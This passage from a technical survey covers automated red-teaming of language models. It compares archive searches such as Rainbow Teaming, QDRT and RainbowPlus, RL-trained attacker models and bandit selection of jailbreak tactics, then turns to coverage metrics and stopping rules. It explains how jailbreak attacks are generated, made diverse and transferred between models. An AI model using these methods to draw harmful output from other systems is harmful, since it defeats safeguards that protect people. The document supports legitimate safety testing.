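Toh and colleagues say they couldn't reproduce the original results and mainly blame their mutator, which had a tenth of the parameters. The rerun in Pala and colleagues supports a narrower version of this explanation. GPT-4's success rate matches the original, so even a small mutator can write attacks that work on this target, but it seems unable to keep to the risk category. The original grid also had different categories, though, and nobody has compared a small and a large mutator in the same search.

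The first two reruns used the same target, mutator, judge and classifier, so the differences between them give an idea of how much results vary by chance. Their totals are close, at 54% and 49%, but their results within categories differ widely. The first breached 4 of the 10 cells for violent crimes, 8 for intellectual property and none for specialised advice, while the second breached 0, 4 and 5 respectively. Ruby Teaming's largest gain was in specialised advice, where it breached 7 cells, but the second rerun breached 5 of them without any memory. A tester should repeat a search several times before concluding that a model is weak or strong in one category.

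The low scores in Dang and colleagues are harder to explain. Their rerun scored 54.36% in one setting and 2.84% in another, which was Gemma-2-9B with starting prompts from a dataset called DangerousQA. With one candidate per iteration, it tried about 10 candidates per cell, compared with about 320 in the original. But this can't be the whole explanation. On Gemma, RainbowPlus kept about 36% of its candidates. If each of 10 candidates has a 36% chance of working, the chance that at least one does is

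1 − 0.64^10 = 99%

Even a short search should then have found a working attack for nearly every cell, so the rerun probably failed to keep the attacks it found or placed its candidates in the wrong cells.

The judge could have caused the first problem, because Dang and colleagues saved memory in the rerun by using the target, Gemma, as its own judge. If Gemma refuses to compare two harmful responses or often picks the wrong one, the old elite stays and the archive hardly changes.

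A sign error could have caused the second. Dang and colleagues restate the Rainbow Teaming algorithm using a formula copied from the original paper, which is missing a minus sign there and so favours the cells with the strongest attacks. If their code uses the same formula, nearly all the candidates would go to cells that already hold a strong attack. Toh and colleagues and Pala and colleagues both print a formula that correctly favours cells with weak attacks.

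So the experiment doesn't show how much better RainbowPlus is than Rainbow Teaming as Samvelyan and colleagues ran it. Measuring that would require a rerun with a separate judge, the corrected formula and the same number of candidates for both methods. Anyone who uses Rainbow Teaming as a baseline should first check that its attack success rate on Llama 2-chat 7B, as judged by GPT-4, is roughly 90%, as it was in the original and one of the reruns.

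### Searches from late 2025 and 2026

Some newer methods change what the archive stores. *RedTWIZ* (2025) adapts Ferret to attacks that extend over several messages, which can expose weaknesses that a single-message search can't find. Each of its grid's 100 cells holds a set of prompts that the search rewrites and scores as one conversation. The score mainly measures whether the conversation gets the target to write malicious code.

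*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* stores each attack as a recipe rather than as free text. A recipe is made up of one of six strategies, one of six encodings and a request from HarmBench. The strategies, encodings and seven harm categories form a grid of 252 cells. Mitra also searches over recipes and argues that they make attacks easier to interpret but shrink the search space. Recipes also avoid the drift between categories that lowered scores in the Rainbow Teaming reruns, because the harm category comes from the chosen request, not from a mutator's rewriting.

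*PersonaTeaming* (2025) changes the mutation step by having the mutator write from the point of view of a particular person, either a security expert or an ordinary user. It can also generate new personas during the search. This is meant to find attacks that a mutator given only a risk category and a style wouldn't produce.

*T-MAP*, the search for attacks on agents, is most similar to Ruby Teaming. It analyses why earlier attacks worked or failed and applies the lessons to other combinations of risk and style, whereas Ruby Teaming's critiques stay in their own cell. It outperformed a search in the style of Rainbow Teaming against GPT-5-mini, a result more relevant today than those on Llama 2. Successful attacks from a zero-shot baseline, which writes attacks without searching, used an average of only 1.2 different sequences of tool calls per environment, far fewer than either search. Coverage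 of the archive is not a definitive measure of diversity, according to the paper, so it also compares the agents' actions and the wording and meaning of the attacks.

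## Training attacker models to cover the grid

An archive search produces a list of attacks, and a tester who wants more attacks for a cell has to search again. The alternative is to train a language model that writes new attacks for whichever cell the tester requests. Kwon and colleagues also argue for training because archive searches use a mutator that doesn't learn from its successes, so the results depend on how well it follows instructions. The reruns of Rainbow Teaming support this argument, since small mutators often strayed from the intended risk category.

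Training also brings back the problem of repetition. Some teams try to prevent it by rewarding variety in wording, meaning or tactics. Wang and colleagues reward the attacker model when its attack falls in the requested cell.

### Rewards for varied wording, meaning and tactics

Hong and colleagues add two bonuses to the usual reward:

reward = harm score − penalty for drifting from the original model + bonus for randomness + bonus for novelty

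The novelty bonus is larger when an attack shares few word sequences with the attacker's earlier attacks, and when its numerical representation is far from theirs. In a test with GPT-2 (2019) as both attacker and target, the attacks became much more varied and drew about as many toxic replies as before. But *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that bonuses based on past attacks encourage variety at first and then weaken as training goes on.

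Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, use a generative flow network, which learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward:

reward = (harm score)^(1/*β*) × (likelihood as ordinary text)^(1/*γ*)

*β* and *γ* set the weights of harm and natural wording, respectively. If two equally natural prompts have harm scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the attacker should write the first 1.5 times as often as the second at *β* = 1. At *β* = 0.1, the ratio rises to about 58, which is close to writing only the highest-scoring prompts.

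Lee and colleagues found it difficult to balance the two settings, so they added a second stage. They collected the prompts from the first stage that passed a threshold for both harm and natural wording, and trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate them all equally. The second stage took less than 5% of the total training time. *DiveR-CT* argues that these networks have no incentive to look for kinds of attack they haven't found yet.

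Training such a network also requires estimating the total reward of all possible prompts, which nobody can calculate. Kwon and colleagues avoid this by comparing prompts in pairs. If prompt A has twice the reward of prompt B, the attacker should write it twice as often, whatever the total is. They also give no reward for gibberish, because harm classifiers tend to score it at about 0.2 to 0.3 and an attacker can get stuck producing it. Their version found 134 unique attacks, compared with 17 for an ordinary flow network, and had a success rate of 92%.

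In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) separate an attack's goal from its method. A language model first generates many specific goals, such as getting instructions for laundering money. Each goal has its own yes-or-no question for the judge, so the attacker gets little reward for eliciting an answer about a milder financial crime.

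Even with varied goals, the attacker kept using a small set of tactics. Beutel and colleagues therefore let it attack the same goal several times, show it its earlier attempts, and reward it for attacks that succeed and differ in style from those attempts. They say that Rainbow Teaming requires people to specify more of what counts as diversity, but specifying it lets the tester see which combinations are still missing.

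### How QDRT trains attackers for requested cells

Wang and colleagues call their method Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming, or QDRT. It uses their 154-cell grid, and its attackers are copies of GPT-2.

Training has two stages. In the first, classifiers assign each prompt in a starting collection to a cell, and the attacker learns to write that prompt when asked for that cell. The second stage is reinforcement learning. The training program picks a cell, the attacker writes an attack for it, the target answers, and the judges determine the reward:

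reward = probability of the requested category × probability of the requested style × harm score

The two probabilities come from the classifiers that sort attacks into cells, and Llama Guard 3 also supplies the harm score. The reward is the product of these three numbers, so the attacker has to get all three right. Suppose it has to write a privacy attack in slang, and the result gets 0.9 for category, 0.8 for style and 0.9 for harm. The reward is 0.65. If the attack is just as harmful but contains hardly any slang, and the style probability is 0.1, the reward drops to 0.08. An average would still be 0.63, so an attacker could ignore the style and still get most of the reward.

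QDRT normally trains four attackers and divides the 11 styles among them. Wang and colleagues split the grid by style because a style usually carries over easily from one risk category to another. The first division is random. After every 400 training steps, the program reassigns the styles according to how often each attacker produces them. The attackers take turns, and each gets the remaining style it produced most often, so one that drifts towards role play will probably be assigned role play. The program has to assign every style, so the last ones may not suit any attacker.

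Attackers also learn from attacks stored in a replay buffer, which make up about half of their training examples. Lee and colleagues' buffer rejects prompts that are too similar to stored ones in wording or meaning. QDRT organises its buffer as an archive, with a separate compartment for each cell. When a compartment is full, a new attack replaces the least harmful one there if it is more harmful. An attack that misses the requested style can therefore still help train the attacker responsible for the style it matches.

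Wang and colleagues tested these parts on three small target models, GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B. Several attackers alone had a higher QD-Score and coverage than a single flow network. Adding the archive buffer improved both, and rewarding the requested cell improved them further. The full method, which also reassigns styles, did best. The paper shows these results only as curves.

On a larger target, Gemma-2-9B, the QD-Score was 91.3 with two attackers, 93.9 with four and 99.6 with eight. The interval between reassignments mattered about as much. The score was 87.3 at 200 steps and 89.1 at 800, both lower than at the usual 400.

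### Results on the 154-cell grid

The main comparison used three open models from 2024. Each entry gives the QD-Score, which can't exceed 154 on this grid, followed by the coverage:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 6.6, 11% | 2.2, 12% | 3.1, 13% |
| Prompts improved with PAIR | 29.6, 37% | 34.8, 32% | 51.3, 35% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1, 40% | 53.2, 66% | 60.0, 46% |
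| Ruby Teaming | 45.5, 58% | 74.8, 82% | 64.6, 54% |
| Fine-tuned attacker, no cell labels | 52.2, 60% | 51.9, 69% | 80.0, 73% |
| Fine-tuned attacker, with cell labels | 64.0, 75% | 66.3, 83% | 101.1, 82% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 64.2, 58% | 63.9, 58% | 81.2, 68% |
| Flow network | 80.2, 74% | 77.0, 75% | 101.3, 80% |
| QDRT | 102.2, 96% | 93.9, 98% | 130.2, 98% |

QDRT has the highest QD-Score and coverage on all three targets. On Llama-3.1-8B, it fills about 148 cells, and the flow network fills about 114. The average harm score per filled cell is about 0.7 for both, so QDRT's higher QD-Score on that model comes from filling more cells.

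On Gemma, an attacker fine-tuned without cell labels covered 69% of the grid. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only harm, reduced its coverage to 58%. The QD-Score still rose from 51.9 to 63.9 because the remaining attacks were more harmful.

Much of the benefit comes from the labels. Fine-tuning an attacker to write prompts for requested cells, without reinforcement learning, gave at least as much coverage as the flow network on every target, and almost the same QD-Score on Qwen. A tester with a labelled collection of attacks could try this first, since it doesn't require querying the target throughout training.

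The style labels in the main comparison came from GPT-4.1. When Qwen3.6-35B, which played no part in training, relabelled the styles, QDRT's lead over the flow network hardly changed:

| QDRT's lead in QD-Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 labels | 22.0 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3.6 labels | 24.5 | 18.2 | 25.6 |

They also sent the attacks developed on Gemma-2-9B to five other models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat, two commercial models from 2025. QDRT's attacks transferred best, but the paper plots this result without giving the values in the text, and a ranking of methods doesn't show how often GPT-5-Chat gave a harmful answer. Coverage is especially uninformative here because an attack keeps its style on any model and fills a cell even if the model refuses. A varied set of attacks will therefore cover much of the grid on any target. To learn about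 GPT-5-Chat's weaknesses, a tester would need the number of breached cells.

Training on two graphics processors took about 48 hours for QDRT and 112 hours for each of the other two reinforcement learning methods. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to QDRT training its attackers in parallel. But all three methods make about the same number of calls to the target and the judges, so a tester who pays for each call would save little by using QDRT. Wang and colleagues report no times for Rainbow Teaming or Ruby Teaming.

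### How fair the comparison is

The comparison favours QDRT because its reward closely matches the score. QDRT trains its attackers to produce the categories and styles on the grid, and it uses the same classifiers to reward attacks and to sort them into cells. The flow network's reward doesn't depend on the grid, so QDRT should cover more of it.

This isn't a problem for a tester who chose the grid because it describes the risks that matter. But the results don't show that QDRT's attacks are more varied in any other way. The relabelling doesn't show this either, because it kept the same 11 styles. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other sets of styles could change the scores and leave this to future work. A stronger test would sort each method's attacks into a second grid that no method had used in training.

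Another problem with the comparison is that Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming started with worse data. They began with the original prompts, which cover 11% of the grid on Llama-3.1-8B, while the trained attackers learned from prompts that Wang and colleagues had already improved with PAIR. Before any attacker training, the improved prompts had a QD-Score of 29.6 and a coverage of 37%, nearly as much as Rainbow Teaming reached by the end.

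The number of attacks may also matter. Suppose an archive search keeps one attack for each of the 154 cells, and the classifiers then sort these attacks afresh. Several will land in the same cell. If the new labels were completely random, the attacks would cover only

1 − (153 ÷ 154)^154 = 63%

of the grid. A trained attacker can write thousands of prompts, which gives it many more chances to fill each cell. The paper doesn't say how many prompts from each method went into the final count. For a fair comparison, both archive searches should start with the improved prompts, and every method should contribute the same number of attacks.

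The flow network may be a weak baseline too, since Kwon and colleagues found about eight times as many unique attacks with their more stable version of it. QDRT works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, so it could also use that version.

**Are the attacks harmful?** Llama Guard 3 assigns the harm scores for every method in the comparison, and the paper reports no human check. The paper prints the highest-scoring attack for each style, and several barely make sense. The one for uncommon dialects is a confused passage that repeats the same few words, and the target's response begins with friendly advice on making the story clearer. Llama Guard 3 scored it at 0.905. The response to the attack for technical terms begins as a plan for a children's workshop on creativity and social media, and it scored 0.998.

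The printed responses break off after a few lines, so the rest might be harmful. But Llama Guard's input includes the attack as well as the response, and alarming words in the attack may be raising the scores. An attacker trained on these scores could learn to include such words whether or not the target's response is harmful.

The style judge may also mislabel garbled text. It has to choose one of 11 styles, so it could easily label broken English as an uncommon dialect. The improved starting prompts apparently contained no examples of misspellings, historical scenarios or uncommon dialects, so GPT-2 had to find these styles by trial and error. Some of the cells counted in the 96% to 98% coverage may therefore hold nothing useful. A tester should have people read at least one attack in each style and the full response to it before relying on such an archive.

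### Covering attacks without an archive

In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) at the bank Capital One search for varied attacks without cells or elites. They start with a public collection of about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics. An earlier method, WildTeaming, combines these at random and has a language model turn each combination into an attack. There are more than 8 trillion ways to combine one request with two tactics, so random sampling tries only a tiny fraction of them. It also doesn't use successful attacks to guide later choices.

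Adaptive Instruction Composition replaces the random choice with a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks from a set of options and learns from the results. Each trial works like this:

1. Draw 500 combinations at random.
2. Convert each request and tactic into ten numbers that represent its meaning.
3. For each combination, have a small neural network predict the chance of success and how uncertain that prediction is.
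4. Draw a random number from a bell curve around each prediction, wider where the uncertainty is greater, and pick the combination with the highest draw.
5. Have the attacker model write the attack, send it to the target, and let Llama Guard 2 mark the response as safe or unsafe.
6. Update the network. If the attack succeeded, block that exact combination from further use.

Step 4 gives unfamiliar combinations a chance. Suppose the network predicts 0.5 for one combination, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.3 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The second will have the higher draw about one time in four. The network can also apply what it learns from one combination to untried ones, because similar texts have similar numbers.

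Zymet and colleagues tested a "subtle" setting, which explores more, and an "aggressive" one, which concentrates on what has worked. The targets were open models from 2023 and 2024. Each entry gives the share of 10,000 trials that succeeded, as judged by Llama Guard 2, and the number of different requests among the successes:

| Target | Random choice | Subtle | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25%, 2,408 | 36%, 3,021 | 57%, 2,613 |
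| Llama-3-70B | 9%, 864 | 16%, 1,321 | 45%, 1,052 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18%, 1,763 | 25%, 2,240 | 56%, 1,900 |

Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports that the system more than doubled the success rate of random choice, but only the aggressive setting did so. The subtle setting raised the rate by between a third and three quarters, but it succeeded with more distinct requests, which were about as varied as those from random choice.

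The search gradually narrowed under the aggressive setting. On Mistral-7B, the average similarity between successful requests rose from 0.147 early on to 0.332 at the end, while under the subtle setting it stayed between 0.148 and 0.159. On Llama-3-70B, the aggressive setting's successes concentrated more on medical and health topics. Using three tactics per attack instead of one partly offset this narrowing. On Llama-3.3-70B, it reduced successes from 5,579 to 3,711 but raised the number of different requests from 1,900 to 2,725.

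The bandit's learning also transfers between models. After training on Mistral-7B, the subtle version succeeded in 18% of trials on Llama-3-70B without further training, slightly more than the version trained on Llama-3-70B. A tester could therefore train on an easy target first and make fewer attempts on a difficult one.

Zymet and colleagues also ran the aggressive version on the 400 requests in HarmBench. It succeeded on 100% of them against Mistral-7B and 93.4% against Llama-3-70B, compared with a published 24.4% for Rainbow Teaming on Llama-3-70B. But the bandit had up to 150 attempts at each request after 10,000 training trials, and the same classifier decided both when to stop and whether the attack had succeeded. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of failed attempts and its errors were independent, it would mark 78% of requests as successes within 150 attempts, even if every attempt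 failed.

This approach is useful because it searches attacks people have already documented, and a tester can add new ones without redesigning a grid. The original collection is also much more detailed than any published grid, with thousands of tactics instead of ten or eleven styles. But the bandit can only combine tactics on the list, although the attacker model may vary them. Zymet and colleagues acknowledge that methods such as AutoDAN-Turbo can learn tactics from scratch.

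It is also harder to see what the search missed. Zymet and colleagues grouped the successes on Llama-3-70B afterwards into 14 groups of requests and nine families of tactics under the subtle setting. Groups made only from successes can't show where the target resisted. A tester could get a more complete map by labelling every request and tactic in advance and recording attempts and successes for each pair. This would give a success rate for each pair, which an archive of elites doesn't provide.

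The bandit favours combinations with high estimated success rates, whereas Rainbow Teaming sends most of its attempts to the cells with the weakest attacks. The bandit's measured rates would therefore be least reliable where the target is strongest. A low success rate for privacy requests with role play, for example, might be based on only a few attempts, so the tester would need to run more trials there before calling the target robust.

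## Measuring coverage and deciding when to stop

A search can run indefinitely, so testers need a way to tell when more attempts are no longer worth the cost. They usually track progress with coverage and QD-Score, but both can be high even when the archive is weak, and neither measures how much the search has missed.

### What coverage and QD-Score leave out

Coverage counts a cell as filled even when the attack in it fails. On Gemma-2-9B, the original prompts in Wang and colleagues' study filled 12% of the 154 cells, or about 18, and had a QD-Score of 2.2. The filled cells therefore averaged a harm score of 0.12, so at most a quarter of them could have held an attack that scored above 0.5.

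The meaning of an empty cell depends on which attacks the archive stores. Wang and colleagues store failed attacks too, so an empty cell in their grid means only that the search found no attack with those labels. On Llama-3.1-8B, Rainbow Teaming left 60% of the cells empty. QDRT left only 4% empty on the same model, so most of the gaps in the Rainbow Teaming archive are not evidence about the target. RainbowPlus stores only attacks that score above a threshold, so an empty cell there could mean hundreds of failed attempts or none. A tester can tell these cases apart by recording the number of attempts for each cell.

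QD-Score rises when a search fills more cells and also when its attacks get stronger. Dividing by the number of filled cells separates the two:

mean harm score per filled cell = QD-Score ÷ (coverage × number of cells)

For QDRT on Llama-3.1-8B, this is 102.2 ÷ (0.96 × 154) = 0.69. The same calculation for the three methods that train an attacker by reinforcement learning gives:

| Llama-3.1-8B | QD-Score | Filled cells | Mean per filled cell |
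|---|---|---|---|
| QDRT | 102.2 | 148 | 0.69 |
| Flow network | 80.2 | 114 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 64.2 | 89 | 0.72 |

The last two columns don't appear in Wang and colleagues' paper; they are calculated from the averages it reports over five runs. QDRT fills 34 more cells than the flow network, which adds about 24 points to its lead. Its slightly lower mean subtracts about 2, so the lead comes entirely from filling more cells.

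The differences between the means are too small to rank the methods on this model. On Gemma-2-9B, the order is the same but the means are further apart (0.62, 0.67 and 0.72). On Qwen2.5-7B, the order reverses, and QDRT has the strongest attacks per cell (0.86, 0.82 and 0.78). The mean can also be biased against a search with high coverage, because the cells that only it filled may be the hardest. Comparing two methods only on cells that both filled would avoid this bias.

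A mean of 0.7 could describe an archive where every attack scores 0.7, or one where 70% score 1 and the rest score 0. An archive profile shows the difference by plotting the share of attacks above each possible threshold. The first section compared two nine-cell archives with the same QD-Score of 3.6. Archive A, with six filled cells, and archive B, with four, have these profiles:

| Share of all nine cells with a score above | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
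|---|---|---|---|
| Archive A | 67% | 44% | 22% |
| Archive B | 44% | 44% | 44% |

The two are equal at the usual cut-off, but half of A's successes would disappear under a stricter one.

A profile should also state its denominator. If the curve shows the share of all cells, the area under it equals the QD-Score divided by the size of the grid. On Llama-3.1-8B, that is 0.66 for QDRT and 0.52 for the flow network. If the curve shows the share of filled cells, the area equals the mean score per filled cell, and the two methods score about equally. Wang and colleagues use the percentage of prompts in the archive, and report that QDRT's curve falls most slowly as the threshold rises. Using all cells is more informative because the curve then shows the share of cells breached at every cut-off.

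### Measuring how different the attacks are

An archive can have full coverage and a high QD-Score while many of its cells hold nearly the same attack. Several measures of text similarity can reveal this, and each picks up a different kind of repetition:

| Measure | What it compares | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU | Short word sequences in each attack and the others | Copied wording | The same idea in new words |
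| ROUGE-L | The longest series of words that two texts share in the same order | A template with the topic swapped | The same idea in new words |
| BERTScore | Individual words, matched by their meaning in context | Close paraphrases | One tactic used on different topics |
| Compression ratio | The archive as a single file | Phrases repeated anywhere | Which attacks are alike |
| Embedding distance | One list of numbers for each whole text | Attacks with similar overall content | One tactic used on different topics |
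| Archive profile | Harm scores | Uneven strength | Any similarity between attacks |

Suppose one archive has ten prompts that use the same role-play frame for different crimes, and another has ten that request help with the same fraud in unrelated ways. The first would probably have high word overlap but well-separated embeddings, because the topics differ. The second would show the opposite. A tester who calculated only one measure would miss the repetition in one of the archives.

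The measures also differ in sensitivity. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the filter against near-copies, ROUGE-L rose from 0.15 to 0.39, but BERTScore rose by only about an eighth. Someone who saw only the BERTScores might conclude that the two archives were about equally varied. A tester can learn what counts as a large difference on each measure by calculating its value for a set of deliberate near-copies and for a set of unrelated attacks.

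Comparisons based on compression are fair only between sets with similar numbers of attacks and similar lengths, since a larger file has more repetition to compress. It also makes sense to leave out failed attacks, which can make an archive look more varied without revealing any weakness.

### How far the results carry over

An archive describes one model in one configuration. Samvelyan and colleagues tested Llama 2-chat 7B, a model from 2023, with different system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message:

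| System prompt | Success rate (GPT-4) | Success rate (Llama Guard) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 95% |
| Asks for helpfulness only | 82% | 93% |
| Asks for helpfulness and safety | 51% | 74% |

Adding a few sentences about safety to the system prompt cut the attack success rate by 41 points, as judged by GPT-4. The prompt also made the model refuse some harmless questions, which is why Llama 2's developers had already dropped it as the default. An archive built without a system prompt could therefore greatly overstate the weaknesses of a product that uses one. It could also understate them if the product's system prompt encourages the model to play along with users.

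Results carry over even less reliably between models. Samvelyan and colleagues took the final archives for four models and ran them on the other three and on GPT-4o. Llama Guard judged the responses, and an attack counted as successful if any of four responses was unsafe:

| Archive built against | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama 3-Instruct 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
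| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

On average, attacks kept about half of the success rate they had on their original target. The 16 transfer rates have a plain average of 46% but range from 1% to 93%. Attacks generally transferred better from safer models to less safe ones than the other way round. Shared ancestry predicted transfer poorly. Vicuna descends from Llama 2, but attacks from its archive succeeded in 93% of attempts against Mistral and only 3% against Llama 2-chat.

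Testing a model only with attacks found on another model can make it look much safer than it is. The 1% result from running the Mistral archive on Llama 2-chat would suggest that the model was almost immune, but a search aimed at Llama 2-chat found working attacks for 95% of the grid. The failure of a stored attack is therefore weak evidence of safety, even though a success is good evidence of a weakness.

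Fixed attack sets have the same problem on current models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) compares responses to plain harmful requests with responses to jailbreak versions of them. The jailbreaks raised the overall rate of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. But they drew fewer unsafe responses than the plain requests on Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. These models may recognise well-known jailbreak formats, or the rewriting may obscure the request. Either way, the result doesn't show that a search designed for these models would fail.

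The overall gap is 7.57 points, down from 19.8 in the benchmark's previous release. The two releases used different models, requests, attacks and judges, so the drop isn't evidence that models became safer. A difference between two archives is weak evidence about the models unless both archives used the same grid, judge, system prompt and query budget.

### A stopping procedure

Once the configuration is fixed, a tester can decide when to stop like this:

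1. Before starting, choose a minimum yield, such as one newly breached cell per thousand queries to the target.
2. Run the search until the yield stays below the minimum for several thousand queries. Record the attempts in each cell.
3. Repeat the whole search with different random seeds, and combine the breached cells.
4. Attack the remaining cells with a different search method.
5. Have another judge relabel the elites. Remove the cells that no longer count as breached, and resume the search there.

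Suppose a run on a 100-cell grid breaches 50 cells in its first 2,000 queries, then 20, 6 and 1 new cells in the next three blocks of 2,000. The yield falls from 25 new cells per thousand queries to 10, 3 and 0.5. The search has slowed with 77 cells breached, but it may not have tested the other 23 equally.

If all attempts in a cell are independent and have the same chance of success, 300 failures in a row rule out a success rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, because 0.99^300 is about 5%. Ten failures rule out only rates above 26%. Attempts in an archive search tend to resemble each other, so in practice the same number of failures is weaker evidence. When a search has breached almost every cell, the yield drops to zero because the grid is full, even if the search could still find new weaknesses within the cells. A finer grid or a count of distinct tactics would then be more useful.

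*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target* (2026) illustrates how much a single run can miss. In its 400 runs, AI models tried to break into the same vulnerable computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56%, but GPT-4o-mini took 98 different paths in 100 runs. GPT-4o-mini was therefore the better choice for finding many ways in, as long as it was run repeatedly.

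Detecting small differences takes many runs. The same paper calculates that 30 runs per attacker give about an 80% chance of detecting a large difference, equivalent to 50% against roughly 86%. Few teams can run 30 full archive searches, so a gap of a few cells between two models will usually remain uncertain.

When a search stops finding breaches, it may only have reached the limits of its own method, so it helps to try a second one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tests a Llama model protected by a defence called SAGE. The Best-of-N attack, which tries many slightly altered copies of a request, succeeded on 3% of harmful behaviours within 100 draws. Another attack, labelled "code", succeeded on 67% within the same number. A tester who used only Best-of-N would have stopped with a very misleading picture of the model's weaknesses, even after repeating the runs many times.

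People can serve as the second method. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares automated and manual attempts on the same set of challenges. Automated attempts had higher success rates on most of them, especially those that required systematic exploration or pattern matching. Manual attempts sometimes did better on challenges that required creative reasoning, where a search that recombines listed styles would presumably struggle too.

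People and programs are hard to compare fairly as attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that participants in open competitions range from experts to beginners, so their average underrates skilled attackers. A program may also make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person and still finish sooner. A tester could give both sides the same budget in money or hours and compare which cells of the archive each breached. Cells that only the people breached would show where the automated search is weak, even if it breached more cells overall.

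*Escaping Alignment* (2026) describes a blind human check of 500 responses, including some from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. People agreed that a response was harmful in only 14% of the cases flagged by one judge, Granite, compared with 79% for the HarmBench classifier and 88% when both judges flagged the response. Using a judge as lenient as Granite would end a search much too early, because false successes would fill the grid and the yield would drop to zero.

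Relabelling doesn't catch attacks that work only once. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore reports how often a vulnerability recurs in independent trials, separately from the number of vulnerabilities and the range of categories. For an archive, rerunning each elite, as recommended earlier, gives this recurrence rate.

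### Estimating what remains unfound

Repeated runs also allow a rough estimate of how much the search would still find. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, and *STADS* (2018) applies their methods to software testing. One of these, the Chao2 estimator, uses the kinds of failure that appeared in exactly one run (*Q*₁) and in exactly two runs (*Q*₂):

estimated total = number found + *Q*₁² ÷ (2 × *Q*₂)

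If five runs breach 70 different cells, 12 of them in only one run and 9 in exactly two, the estimated total is 70 + 144 ÷ 18 = 78 cells. Many cells breached in only one run suggest that another run would add more. The estimator suits separate runs better than attacks within a run, because those attacks descend from one another. The estimate is a lower bound and covers only cells this search can breach, so it leaves out any that need a trick the mutator doesn't know.

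A related method, the Good–Turing estimator, gives the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind:

chance of a new kind = kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes this formula for deciding when to release software. A defect reported only once might belong to a large reserve of rare defects, and the formula assumes that every such defect does. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, it averaged 29.3%, while the true value averaged 27.7%.

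However, "upper bound" is too strong a name for this estimate, which was at or above the true value in only 53% of samples in the same simulation. A developer who relied on it would have underestimated the risk in the other 47%. With 100 reports, the estimate was at or above the true value in 89% of samples.

The formula also doesn't work on a finished archive, which keeps one attack per cell, so every kind appears exactly once and the estimate is always 100%. A tester would need the full log of attempts, including repeated successes. Even then, the estimate would describe what the search finds, not what users encounter. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas explain this with fuzzers, programs that test software with generated inputs. How often a fuzzer hits a bug depends on how it generates inputs, so a bug it rarely hits may be one that users encounter every day.

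*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimator to situations that a tester has observed, but fewer times than a chosen minimum. This would suit a grid where some cells received hundreds of attempts and others only four.

An ordinary confidence bound assumes a sample size chosen in advance. If a tester checks after every batch and stops as soon as the result looks good, the bound will fail more often than its stated error rate. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that stays valid however often the tester checks.

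The method works like a series of bets. Suppose the developer wants to show that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 10%. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and, in a simple version, multiplies it by 1.1 after each session without a new kind of failure and by 0.1 after each session with one. If the true chance is exactly 10%, the gambler gains nothing on average:

0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1

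As long as a session has a 10% or greater chance of finding a new kind of failure, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. Reaching 20 is therefore strong evidence that the chance of finding a new kind has fallen below 10%. Reaching 20 takes 32 sessions in a row without a new kind, and a single new kind sets the gambler back about 25 sessions. New kinds are frequent early in testing and would soon ruin the gambler, so the full method averages over many starting points and bet sizes.

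Li and colleagues tested it on 4,961 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to bring the bound below 10%. That is a lot of testing for a loose bound, since only about a fifth of the sessions were candidates for failure. Having an imperfect automatic judge do most of the labelling cut the number of expert labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

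The guarantee requires tasks that are independent and that come from real use or from a distribution whose difference from real use is known. An archive search meets neither condition, because each attack depends on earlier ones and nobody knows how often users would send it. A trained attacker that no longer changes produces independent attacks, so a tester could apply the method to it, but the bound would cover only failures that this attacker causes.

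**Forecasts for a larger number of attempts.** Some methods predict what would happen with more queries than the tester can afford. *Depth, Not Breadth* assumes that each harmful request has its own chance of success per draw, that these chances follow a Beta distribution (a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1), and that a share *p*₀ of requests never works. For one simple shape of the curve, the formula is:

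success rate after *N* draws = (1 − *p*₀) × *N* ÷ (*N* + *β*)

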